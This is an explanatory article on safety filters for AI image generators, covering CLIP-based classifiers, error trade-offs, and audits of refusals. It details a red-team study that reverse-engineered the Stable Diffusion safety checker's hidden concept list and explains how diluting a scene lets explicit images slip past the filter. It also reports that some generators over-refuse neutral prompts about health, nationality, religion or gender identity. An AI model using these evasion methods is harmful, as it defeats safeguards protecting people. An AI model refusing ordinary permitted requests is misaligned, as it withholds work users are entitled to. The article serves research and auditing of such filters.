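# Safety filters for AI image generators, and why harmful imagery depends on context

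## What is an image safety filter?

An AI image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. An image safety filter is an automatic check attached to the generator that blocks a prompt or the resulting picture if it contains material the service prohibits, typically sexual content, violence, hate symbols or self-harm. A prompt filter checks the user's text, and an output filter checks the finished picture. Developers use the label NSFW ("not safe for work") for sexual content and sometimes for other disturbing pictures.

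Many output filters use a fixed taxonomy, a list of unsafe categories that the developer sets when building the filter and applies in every setting. This is simple to run, but how harmful a picture is often depends on where and why it appears. A picture of an unclothed body may be pornography on one website and a teaching aid in a nursing course, but a filter with a single "nudity" category treats both the same way.

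### From request to picture

When a user asks a generator for a battle scene, the prompt filter acts first. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words. More advanced kinds use a classifier, a program that has learned from many labelled examples to sort its inputs into categories. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), a paper on detecting NSFW content, describes both. A prompt filter can save computation by stopping a request before the generator starts.

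A filter that checks only the prompt can't reliably predict what the picture will show. While building the classifier described in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI staff found that prompts flagged as unsafe could still produce safe pictures. Prompts with no sexual meaning also occasionally led an early version of the model to produce suggestive images, particularly of women.

If the prompt passes, the generator makes the picture. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. The model itself can be a kind of safeguard, producing something harmless in response to a prohibited request if its developer trained it to. Some researchers also add a check during generation. The *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), for instance, looks for NSFW content in the model's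 intermediate outputs, before the picture is finished.

The output filter then examines the finished image. It can catch a violation even if the prompt was innocent, but according to *Seeing It Before It Happens*, the service has already used the computing time by then. An output filter that receives only the picture also has no information about who asked for it, why, where it will appear, or whether a recognisable person in it agreed to be shown.

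Finally, the service delivers the picture or refuses, in which case it may return a blank image or a message. OpenAI added another option for DALL·E 3. When the output filter detected sexualised content, the system resubmitted the prompt with a setting that steered the generator away from whatever had triggered the filter.

Recent commercial systems combine several of these checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks each request against policy before it reaches the generator. A second model, which handles both text and images, inspects everything that goes into the generator, including any photograph uploaded for editing, and then the result before the user gets it. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce violations. With the larger of its two models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe picture, the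 safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a violating picture that would have reached the user.

How much the system relied on its filters varied greatly by subject. For hateful content, the generator produced something safe 87.7% of the time, leaving little for the filters to block. For sexual content it did so only 10.4% of the time, and the safeguards had to block 89.1%. These are OpenAI's own figures, based on automatic labelling, and the company cautions that such prompts are not representative of everyday use. The prompts were also all meant to violate the policy, so the figures don't measure how many acceptable pictures the system blocks.

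### Comparing a picture with a word

A classifier usually judges a picture by its embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image or a text. Images and texts with similar content have similar embeddings, so the classifier can compare them. Many filters get their embeddings from CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

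CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that produce embeddings in the same space. They train on large batches of captioned pictures, 32,768 pairs at a time in the original work. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that training compares every picture in the batch with every caption and adjusts the networks so that true pairs score high and mismatched pairs score low. Pictures that people would describe in similar words therefore end up with similar embeddings, as another textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), explains.

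The score is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The highest possible value is 1.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. A picture with the embedding (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the phrase "a violent scene" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1. The cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the picture is very close to the phrase. A second picture, with the embedding (−0.28, 0.96), scores −0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.352. Real embeddings contain far more numbers. The version of CLIP that Qu, Shen and colleagues used in *UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of eight image classifiers, represents each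 picture with 768.

CLIP can sort pictures without further training. A developer lists some class names, and CLIP picks the one whose embedding best matches the picture's. When the list contains only harmful things, even the best match may be a poor one, so the developer sets a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a picture. With a threshold of 0.9 in the example, the filter blocks the first picture and lets the second through.

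The method measures how closely an image matches a description. A press photograph of a massacre and a picture celebrating one could both match the words "dead bodies in a street", so a filter cannot distinguish them by the similarity score alone.

### Types of image classifier

NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, is a supervised neural network. Developers give this kind of network a large set of labelled pictures, and it learns to predict the labels directly from the pixels. Qu and colleagues report that the version of NudeNet they tested learned from about 160,000 automatically labelled images. Such networks are small and fast, but they cover only the categories in their training data, so NudeNet can't detect hate symbols.

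It takes less computing to leave CLIP unchanged and train a small classifier on its embeddings. Because CLIP has already learned to represent pictures, the classifier needs few examples. One such classifier in *UnsafeBench* learned from 800 labelled images and sorts pictures into five categories: sexually explicit, violent, shocking, hateful and political. Q16, another tool built on CLIP, compares each picture with two text embeddings, one tuned to represent morally positive images and the other morally negative ones, and picks the closer one. The filter that ships with Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, compares each picture's CLIP embedding with a stored list of concepts.

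Vision-language models are the newest type. They take an image and text together and answer in text, so a developer can state in ordinary language what counts as unsafe. A policy-conditioned guard uses this ability to judge an image against a written policy supplied with it. But when Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of that period, classifying 1,000 images took about 50 minutes and cost about $20. The answers were sometimes long sentences, so the researchers had to train a separate language model to turn them into "safe" or "unsafe".

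### Two kinds of error

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks an acceptable image and a false negative when it lets a violating image through. The table below shows how an imaginary filter performs at three thresholds on 1,000 images, 100 of which violate the rules.

| Threshold | Violating, blocked | Violating, let through (false negatives) | Acceptable, blocked (false positives) | Acceptable, let through | Precision | Recall | F1 |
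|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 891 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Precision is the share of blocked images that violate the rules. At the middle threshold the filter blocks 125 images, of which 80 violate, so precision is 80/125 = 0.64. Recall is the share of violating images that the filter blocks, here 80/100 = 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches 15 more violating images but wrongly blocks 135 more acceptable ones. Raising it to 0.7 lets through nearly all the acceptable images but also half the violating ones. All three rows use the same filter, so choosing a threshold means judging whether blocking acceptable images or missing violating ones does more damage.

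F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Qu and colleagues chose it for that reason. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when they only told it to classify an image as safe or unsafe, and 0.68 and 0.71 with two other prompts that defined the unsafe categories.

An F1 score also doesn't show which kind of error a filter makes more often. On hateful images, GPT-4V had a lower F1 than Q16 (0.423 against 0.533) because it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the acceptable images, compared with 16.6% for Q16. But GPT-4V missed only 14.4% of the hateful images, while Q16 missed 30.6%. A service that cares most about keeping hate symbols out might reasonably prefer GPT-4V, and Qu and colleagues note that misses may matter more to model providers.

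AUC-ROC summarizes a filter's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at each threshold. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable images that the filter blocks (20%, 5% and 1% in the table, from the lowest threshold to the highest). This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen violating image scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Joining the imaginary filter's three points with straight lines gives about 0.94.

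Moving a filter's threshold trades false positives against missed violations, but better training can reduce one without increasing the other. OpenAI reported nearly this result for DALL·E 3's output filter, a small model on top of an unchanged CLIP encoder. After engineers tuned the training, cleaned up the labels and added new examples, the filter's false positive rate on one test set fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while the share of violations it caught fell only from 88.9% to 88.1%. Some of the new examples were acceptable pictures with a sexual image pasted into one small area, because the filter had been missing violations that filled only part of the frame. The first version caught 1.6% of a set of 64 difficult images, many of them of this sort. The final version, which also examined three overlapping sections of each picture instead of only the centre, caught 78.1%.

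Precision depends on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 images violate the rules, the imaginary filter at its middle threshold catches 8 of them but also blocks about 50 acceptable images, and its precision drops from 0.64 to about 0.14. Test sets usually contain a large share of violating images, while ordinary traffic probably contains far fewer, so test results can overstate a filter's precision in use. The number of wrongly blocked images also grows with volume. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), OpenAI says its users create 4 billion images a week. If nearly all of those are acceptable, a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly block about 40 million images a week.

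### Why check the picture afterwards?

Developers can try to make a generator incapable of producing prohibited pictures by removing such pictures from its training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this with violent and sexual images. The company set the filters to remove too many images rather than too few, reasoning that teaching a model new things later would be much easier than making it forget. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of what they removed did not violate the content policy. They also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% but of "man" by only 6%, leaving fewer women relative to men in the training data. OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. For DALL·E 3, it loosened the broad filters on its training data and used narrower ones for the worst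 material, partly to reduce this bias.

Developers also have to consider cost and speed. The machine-learning blog tuananhbui89 cites an estimate of about $50,000 to train a model of Stable Diffusion's class from scratch, excluding data preparation. That is too expensive to repeat each time a user reports a new problem. A developer can quickly update an output filter to cover new cases, such as the other celebrities who asked for similar protection after fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online in January 2024. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, falls between retraining and output filtering in cost and speed. It can suppress a concept in a few hours, but according to the blog, the ability remains in the model and is just harder to use.

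A separate filter can also vary by customer. Black Forest Labs' documentation for its image generator *FLUX.2-dev* describes filters for gore and other material that developers using the company's paid service can adjust to their own risks and legitimate uses.

Keeping the filter separate from the model becomes a weakness once the model leaves the developer's servers. FLUX.2-dev is an open-weight model, so anyone who accepts its licence can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own computer and switch off the accompanying filter. Black Forest Labs therefore also filtered the training data and fine-tuned the model to resist requests for non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images of real people made without their consent). The licence requires users to keep filters in place or review the images by hand. The company may contact known deployers at random to check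 that they comply, but it cannot check operators it does not know about.

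## How does the Stable Diffusion filter decide?

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022. The output filter for version 1.4, called the safety checker, was added to the code only three days earlier, and its developers did not document how it worked. CompVis, the research group that shared the filter, would normally describe it in the *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, but that page gives no test results and has "More information needed" under most of its headings. The code was public, however, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the filter's procedure from it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

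The filter's design is now old, but it is still a useful example because anyone can inspect every step. A reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* says that the software for Stable Diffusion XL, a later version, leaves the filter out, and explains how to add it back.

### The procedure

The filter receives the finished picture and nothing else. It then works through five steps.

1. The code adjusts the picture's pixel values so that their average and spread resemble those of the pictures CLIP trained on.
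2. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a single embedding.
3. The filter calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and three stored embeddings, the "special care" concepts, which refer to children. Each has its own threshold. If the picture exceeds any of the three, the filter lowers all the thresholds in the next step by 0.01.
4. The filter calculates the similarity between the picture and 17 more stored embeddings, the unsafe concepts, all of them sexual. Each of these also has its own threshold.
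5. If at least one of the 17 similarities exceeds its threshold, the filter replaces the picture with a black one.

The developers produced all 20 stored embeddings by running short English words and phrases through CLIP's text encoder.

As a formula, let v be the picture's embedding, c₁ to c₁₇ the unsafe concepts with thresholds t₁ to t₁₇, and s₁ to s₃ the special-care concepts with thresholds u₁ to u₃. The filter blocks the picture if, for at least one i from 1 to 17,

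cos(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a > 0

where a = 0.01 if cos(v, sⱼ) > uⱼ for at least one j from 1 to 3, and a = 0 otherwise.

The pseudocode in the appendix to Rando and colleagues' paper reverses the adjustment, using 0 for a match and 0.01 for no match. The paper's main text is correct, as is the code from Hugging Face (2023), the company whose software library distributes the filter. In the code, matching two special-care concepts lowers the thresholds no further than matching one, and a special-care match alone never blocks a picture. The standard version of the code rounds each result to three decimals before comparing it with zero, so a similarity of 0.2004 does not count as exceeding a threshold of 0.20.

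The table below applies the rule to an imaginary picture and three imaginary concepts. The margin is the left-hand side of the formula, and the filter blocks the picture if any margin is positive.

| Concept | Threshold | Similarity | Margin, no special-care match | Margin, special-care match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.160 | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.195 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.205 | −0.015 | −0.005 |

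Without a special-care match, all three margins are negative and the user gets the picture. A match effectively lowers the threshold for concept B to 0.19, which is below the picture's similarity of 0.195, so the user gets a black square. The picture is more similar to concept C than to B, but C has a higher threshold and does not trigger the filter.

The real thresholds for the 17 concepts lie between 0.18 and 0.22 on a scale that ends at 1. CLIP rarely gives a picture and a text a high score, even when they belong together. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critique of image collections gathered from the web, shows pictures whose reasonably accurate captions score below 0.3. A change of 0.01 therefore matters, since it is a quarter of the distance between the lowest and highest thresholds.

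People chose these thresholds by hand. The model card for Stable Diffusion, reproduced on DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* page, refers to a "hand-engineered weight" for each concept, but CompVis' card for the filter does not explain how they chose the values. According to a comment in the code, operators can make the filter stronger by raising the starting value of *a*, but it will then block more harmless pictures. Raising *a* moves all 17 thresholds at once.

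The filter blocks a picture that matches any one of its 17 concepts. A strong resemblance to "a swimming pool" or "an anatomy lesson" cannot offset that match, because the filter stores no harmless concepts. By contrast, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes Q16, the CLIP-based tool from the previous section, as converting its similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, so a higher score for one description lowers the probability of the others.

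Users don't learn which concepts triggered a refusal. The code identifies the matches but returns only a yes or no, and the software then shows a general warning about possible NSFW content and suggests trying again. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) describes getting a black square for a harmless picture involving dolphins. She could only guess that its embedding was close to one of the 17 concepts.

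### One embedding for the whole scene

A picture usually breaks a nudity rule if any part of it is explicit. The filter, however, compares its concepts with a single embedding of the whole picture, which the explicit part may barely affect. Rando and colleagues identify this as a reason explicit pictures get through, and adversarial prompts exploit it.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, give a mathematical argument for why the parts of a scene dilute one another. Take two objects whose separate embeddings are p and q, each of length 1. The embedding m of a picture showing both should be close to p and q and far from the embeddings of all other objects. The best m is therefore the one that maximises

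m · p + m · q − (the sum of m · r over every other object r)

Let S be the sum of all the object embeddings, including p and q. The expression equals m · (2p + 2q − S). If the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions, they nearly cancel out, so S is close to zero and the best m points roughly in the direction of p + q. The embedding of a picture of two objects is therefore a blend of the two objects' embeddings.

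If the embeddings of two objects, p and q, are at right angles, an equal blend of them has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to each. An equal blend of four such embeddings has a similarity of 0.5 to each. Suppose a picture showing only a violating object scores 0.26 against a concept with a threshold of 0.20. Adding an equally prominent object with no similarity to the concept lowers the score to about 0.18, so the filter lets the picture through even though the violating object is still there.

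This argument concerns an idealised version of CLIP. Kang and colleagues note that real CLIP embeddings are unevenly spread, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Experiments with the real model are consistent with that direction. *DetailCLIP* (2022) reports that CLIP got steadily worse at matching pictures with texts across sets in which the largest object took up less and less of the frame.

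CLIP's response to an object depends on the object's position as well as its size. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) broke CLIP's image embeddings down into weighted lists of concepts, and found that "dog" dropped out of the highly weighted concepts when a dog was moved from the centre of a picture to the edge. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that CLIP barely responded to a person in pictures dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus. The paper attributes this partly to CLIP's training on captions from the web, which led it to focus on the most conspicuous object and its surroundings. This focus is useful for matching pictures with captions, but a safety filter also has to detect things that a caption would leave out.

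The embedding still contains some information about small parts of the image. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple classifiers to read the properties of individual objects from CLIP's image embeddings. Accuracy was about 0.9 with two objects and fell to about 0.6 with many, still well above chance. The images were artificial scenes of simple shapes from the CLEVR dataset, so the figures may not carry over to photographs. But they suggest that some of the loss occurs when the embedding is compared with a word, rather than in the embedding.

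### Blocked by association

The filter also inherits whatever associations CLIP learned from its captions, including false ones. *Multimodal datasets* gives an example unrelated to nudity. CLIP scored the similarity between an official portrait of Barack Obama and a caption from a conspiracy theory above 0.3, which was high enough to pass a cut-off for selecting captioned pictures.

Rando and colleagues found a similar problem in the safety checker when they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a swimming pool in a swimsuit. The request had no sexual content, but the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. All the blocked examples they published exceeded the threshold for the concept "nsfw", and some also exceeded the thresholds for other concepts. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, the actress Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", the filter blocked none of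 the pictures. They concluded that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to "nsfw".

With only 15 pictures, the blocking rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 79%. Rando and colleagues do not state how many pictures they made of each comparison subject. If they also made 15 of each, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 8 blocked pictures of Trump to 0 of another subject only about once in 900 comparisons, so the difference is probably real for this prompt. A zero is weak evidence that the filter never blocks a subject, because a subject blocked 18% of the time would still get through 15 attempts unblocked about once in 20 tests.

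The test also can't show how common such errors are, because the researchers reported a case they happened to notice and did not search systematically. The pictures themselves may explain the different results for Trump and Biden, since Stable Diffusion made a new one for every attempt and may have shown Trump with more bare skin or in different poses. Running the filter on closely matched photographs of different people would test whether the filter itself treats them differently.

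Stöckl (2022) provides a much larger sample in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*. He used version 1.4 to make ten pictures from the definition of each of 26,204 nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. The filter blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures, or 1.76%. Some of these blocks were clearly mistakes, such as those for "system clock", but others were presumably correct, because the nouns included sexual terms. Even if all of them had been mistakes, the filter would have wrongly blocked fewer than 1 in 50 pictures. Together with the Trump pictures, this suggests that false positives are rare across ordinary subjects but can be frequent for a subject that CLIP associates with a forbidden word.

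Such errors are more serious if they disproportionately affect particular groups of people. CompVis' model card repeats a warning from CLIP's developers, who found significant disparities by race and gender when they had CLIP sort photographs of people into categories that included crime and non-human animals. The card does not report whether the safety checker has similar disparities.

*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) looked for a difference by gender, using the captions of 4,614 real photographs as prompts. The filter flagged 36 of the resulting pictures. Women appeared in 35.04% of the original photographs but 51.61% of the flagged pictures. This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because 51.61% corresponds to 16 pictures out of 31, presumably the flagged pictures with a usable gender label. About 11 would have matched the women's share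 of the photographs, so the finding may rest on five extra pictures. The study also could not determine whether Stable Diffusion made more sexual pictures of women or the filter judged pictures of women more severely.

The same uncertainty applies to two other studies. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), the filter blocked 17 of the 150 pictures researchers requested of a woman from Colombia, Venezuela or Peru. The pictures that passed also scored high on a measure of sexualisation, so some of the blocks were probably correct and the generator was at least partly to blame, though a user who wants an ordinary portrait gets a black square either way. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) reports that "transgender" was the identity term that most often led to a black square, while the filter still let through some pornographic pictures. Its researchers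 concluded that such filters probably help to erase non-cisgender people (those whose gender differs from the one assigned at birth) from generated imagery.

False positives also make the filter poorly suited to counting inappropriate pictures. The researchers who developed Safe Latent Diffusion, a method for steering Stable Diffusion away from inappropriate content during generation, needed a classifier to count the inappropriate pictures that remained. They did not use the safety checker because of its "high false positive rate", although they considered it suitable for warning users and hiding possibly inappropriate pictures. They did not publish a figure for the false positive rate.

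Instead, the researchers counted a picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. This combination also produced false positives. In a test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, it flagged 10% of the pictures made with the method's strongest setting, but the researchers estimated that its false positive rate was also about 10%, so they could not tell how many of the flagged pictures were really inappropriate.

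### Checking regions and retraining

Rando and colleagues suggest dividing a picture into its components and checking each one separately. A violating object would then fill most of its own section, and the scenery would affect the result less. OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 3 already checks overlapping sections, but OpenAI also changed the filter's training examples, so checking sections may explain only part of the filter's improvement.

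Checking every possible section would take far too long. According to *DetailCLIP*, the number of possible sections grows with the fourth power of the picture's side length, so doubling the side multiplies the number by about 16. A practical filter has to check a small number of sections that together cover objects of different sizes.

Checking more sections also creates more chances for a false positive. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless sections and its errors are independent, it will wrongly block 8.6% of harmless pictures divided into nine sections. The increase would be smaller in practice, because neighbouring sections tend to produce the same errors. Checking each section separately also removes context that may make the picture acceptable, such as the museum wall around a painting of a nude.

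The second suggestion is to retrain CLIP so that explicit content has more influence on the embedding. But if the embedding still contains information about small objects, as the experiments with simple shapes suggest, a developer might be able to train a classifier to use that information without changing CLIP. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3.

Kang and colleagues propose a method between the two remedies. It compares every small patch of a picture with every word of a text, and a small neural network converts the resulting grid of similarities into a score. The method outperformed ordinary CLIP scoring on a range of general benchmarks, but they did not test it as a safety filter.

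Checking an image section by section would do little for the swimsuit pictures of Trump, because one section would still contain his face. Retraining could help if the examples included harmless pictures like those the filter wrongly blocks. Rewording a concept to exclude swimwear is unlikely to work, since CLIP handles negation badly. Kang and colleagues report that search engines built on CLIP return yellow coats for the query "not a yellow coat". They also prove that no embedding space of this type can correctly represent both negation and the basic content of pictures.

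## What was on its hidden list, and should such lists be public?

The Stable Diffusion filter's code stores its 20 concepts as CLIP embeddings, not words. A developer building an app with the filter could read all of its code without learning what it blocks. Rando and colleagues therefore set out to recover the words.

### Recovering the words

Their method comes from password security. Websites usually store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, because it is practically impossible to calculate the password from it. But anyone can scramble a guess in the same way and see whether the result matches. A computer can quickly try every common word this way, which security researchers call a dictionary attack. The attack easily finds a password that is a common word, but it is hopeless against a long random one.

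The filter's concepts had the same weakness, because they were probably short English phrases for things a service would want to block, and there are not many of those. CLIP's text encoder is public, so Rando and colleagues could embed each candidate phrase and calculate its cosine similarity to the stored embeddings. A similarity of 1 meant they had found the phrase. Their candidates were the 10,000 most common English words, plus lists of offensive words, body parts and the names of large Reddit forums. Testing them all took about a minute on one graphics processor.

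CLIP embeddings are also easier to reverse than hashes because phrases with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a guess close to the right phrase gets a high score. Hashes give no such clue, since changing one letter of a password produces a completely different hash. The high scores for close guesses helped the researchers identify concepts of more than one word. Testing every pair of 10,000 words would have meant 100 million candidates and taken about a week at the same speed. Instead, the researchers looked at the ten single words closest to each unmatched embedding and guessed the phrase from those.

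They matched 15 of the 17 unsafe concepts exactly and came close on the other two, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They also matched two of the three special-care concepts exactly and the third at 0.94.

After releasing the paper, the researchers learned that the list already existed in plain text, in a settings file published by LAION, the organisation behind the captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. The introduction to the repository, *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, describes a different filter, a small classifier that gives each picture a score between 0 and 1. Nothing in the file connected it to Stable Diffusion, and the developers had not mentioned it when a user asked what the hidden concepts were.

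The file showed that the exact matches were correct and contained the three missing phrases. One of the near matches had missed that the real phrase specified a child. A similarity of 0.93 was enough to identify the subject but not the exact meaning. The file also lists five special-care concepts, while the filter uses three, and Rando and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### What the list covered

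All 17 unsafe concepts concern sex or nudity. Some are general terms such as "sexual" and "nude", some are anatomical or slang words, and a few are labels for adult material, such as "nsfw" and "18+". The three special-care concepts cover depictions of children. None of the 20 concerns violence, gore or self-harm, and when Rando and colleagues asked for violent and gory scenes in plain words, the filter did not block the pictures.

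Users could easily have assumed that the filter detected more than sexual content. natolambert proposed a short description of the filter for Stable Diffusion's model card in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, and the maintainers accepted it. A user then asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected "besides nudity". It detected only other sexual content. An app builder who assumed it also detected violence might have released a product for a general audience without adding a filter for violence.

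With the recovered words, the researchers could also explain some mistaken blocks. One user had shared abstract pictures that the filter rejected, and the researchers found that these pictures matched "nude" and one of the special-care concepts.

### Reasons for secrecy

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the concepts. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to minimise users' exposure to explicit content. The text natolambert added to the model card says the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter".

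The first reason justifies keeping obscene words off the model's main page, but not keeping the filter's scope secret. App builders most needed to know that the filter covered sexual content but not violence, and this could have been stated in one sentence without any explicit words. Rando and colleagues considered the concern valid but thought the disadvantages of secrecy outweighed it.

On the second reason, they cited the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Good documentation also lets outsiders find faults and adapt the filter to their own products. Their other objection was that a hidden list can conceal censorship. An operator could add a politician or a protest symbol, and users would see the same black square. They made a similar complaint about OpenAI, which had described its filter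 for DALL·E without listing the exact concepts it blocked.

An obvious argument against publishing the list is that it helps people evade the filter. Kerckhoffs' principle doesn't fully answer this. A cipher's design can be public because the cipher still has a secret key, which its users can change if someone steals it, but a list of blocked concepts has no key. Someone who knows which words a prompt filter rejects can choose others, and someone who has an output filter's concepts and thresholds can look for gaps without sending the service a suspicious series of requests.

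For Stable Diffusion, however, secrecy gave very little protection. Outsiders recovered the list within two months of the public release, using about a minute of computing. The downloadable version of the model came without the filter anyway, as Boykis notes. Users could also weaken the filter by adding unrelated detail to a scene, without knowing which concepts were on the list. The filter did not check for violence, so people who wanted violent pictures had nothing to evade. Hiding the list mainly kept honest developers from knowing what the filter blocked.

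The argument for secrecy is stronger when a company runs the filter on its own servers, because outsiders have no embeddings to search and the company can suspend accounts that keep triggering refusals. But publishing a filter's categories is very different from publishing its exact words and thresholds. People trying to make prohibited violent pictures will already expect a violence filter, so confirming that one exists tells them little, while app builders need to know whether there is one.

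### Inferring the rules from refusals

To audit a commercial generator, researchers have to send it requests, record which ones it refuses and work out the rules from the pattern. The method is older than image generators. Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) used it to study which engravings Apple allowed on its products. Apple had published no rules, but the researchers found 1,045 blocked keywords for mainland China, more than for any of the other five regions they tested. They warned that they had probably missed some rules, since a tester finds a blocked word only by trying it.

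Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, applied the same approach to five image generators: three Stability AI models, Midjourney, and DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's Image Creator. They wrote 161 prompts, mostly for realistic portraits of people who may face social stigma, and sent each one to all five generators. About 24% of the 805 attempts were moderated in some way. An immediate rejection suggested a prompt filter, while a withheld picture or a black screen suggested an output filter.

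The refusals did not always match the published rules. Four of the five models rejected a prompt about anorexia. OpenAI was the only provider whose guidelines listed health as a restricted subject, yet Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 blocked the most health prompts. All the providers prohibited "shocking" content, a category vague enough to cover almost any of these refusals. Every model except Midjourney refused to generate an image of a pole dancer, but all five generated one of a mafia boss.

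Politics was a clearer case. DALL·E 3 moderated 12 of the 13 political prompts, while the other four models moderated none. In half of those 12 cases, the only sign of moderation was that the user got fewer than the usual four pictures. OpenAI's guidelines listed politics as restricted, but the researchers used the model through Microsoft's service, and Microsoft's guidelines didn't list it.

Riccio and colleagues did not repeat the prompts to see how much the results varied, so individual findings are uncertain. For example, an auditor who tried the prompt for Donald Trump in a swimsuit only once would have had a 47% chance of seeing no block from the Stable Diffusion filter.

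*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) counted a prompt as refused only after at least five failed attempts. Almost all of DALL·E 3's refusals were for political prompts, and they depended heavily on the region. The refusal rate was 72% for China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine and 50% for Russia, but under 17% for English-speaking countries. Google's Imagen 3 refused none of the prompts. Even a user who knew that OpenAI restricted political prompts would not expect requests about China to fail at least four times as often as requests about an English-speaking country. This gives some support to the worry about hidden censorship but doesn't establish a motive. Each test paired a country with its language, so the filter may have handled some languages worse than others.

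Studies of other topics have found similar patterns. In *CuRe* (2025), which tests how well generators depict different cultures, DALL·E 3 returned a picture for only 33.5% of requests in the "people" category, against 94.75% for architecture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned one for 98.82% of the requests in the "people" category. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which measures stereotypes in generated pictures, got no picture from Google's Nano Banana 2 for 44.0% of its prompts about race and 29.9% of those about religion. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return a picture for only 0.3% of all requests. Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. This suggests that mentioning a nationality or religion can be enough to cause a refusal, even when the request isn't hostile.

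A refusal also doesn't show which part of the system caused it, though researchers can narrow this down by changing one part of the request at a time. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 models with 1,809 prompts for celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. They used each service's error codes to separate content refusals from technical failures. The three models they ran on their own computers refused nothing, while the eleven commercial models refused between about 1% and 50% of the prompts. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of the prompts that named their subject, and nearly all of those that named a celebrity or fictional character. When prompts described the subject without naming it, the 14 models refused only 7–8% of them on average. Names in the text therefore seem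 to trigger many of these refusals. Models from the same company had similar refusal rates, so Hoag and colleagues suggest that these models may share a filter.

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) similarly concludes that the safeguards on systems that edit existing pictures respond mainly to the text. It paired safe and unsafe pictures with neutral and harmful instructions. OpenAI's system blocked 81.6% of the harmful instructions, but only 22.4% of neutral instructions applied to unsafe pictures. OpenAI may allow some neutral edits to such pictures, in which case part of the gap would reflect its policy rather than a failure to recognise what the pictures show.

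Sending a filter fixed photographs avoids some of this uncertainty, because the auditor knows which picture it received. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) did this by accident while asking vision-language models to predict viewers' emotions. GPT-4.1 blocked only nudity and explicit sexual scenes, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked severe injuries, corpses and predators eating their prey. These filters protect models that interpret pictures rather than generate them, but the comparison shows what Rando and colleagues also found in the embeddings, that one filter covers gore and another does not.

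### What developers disclose now

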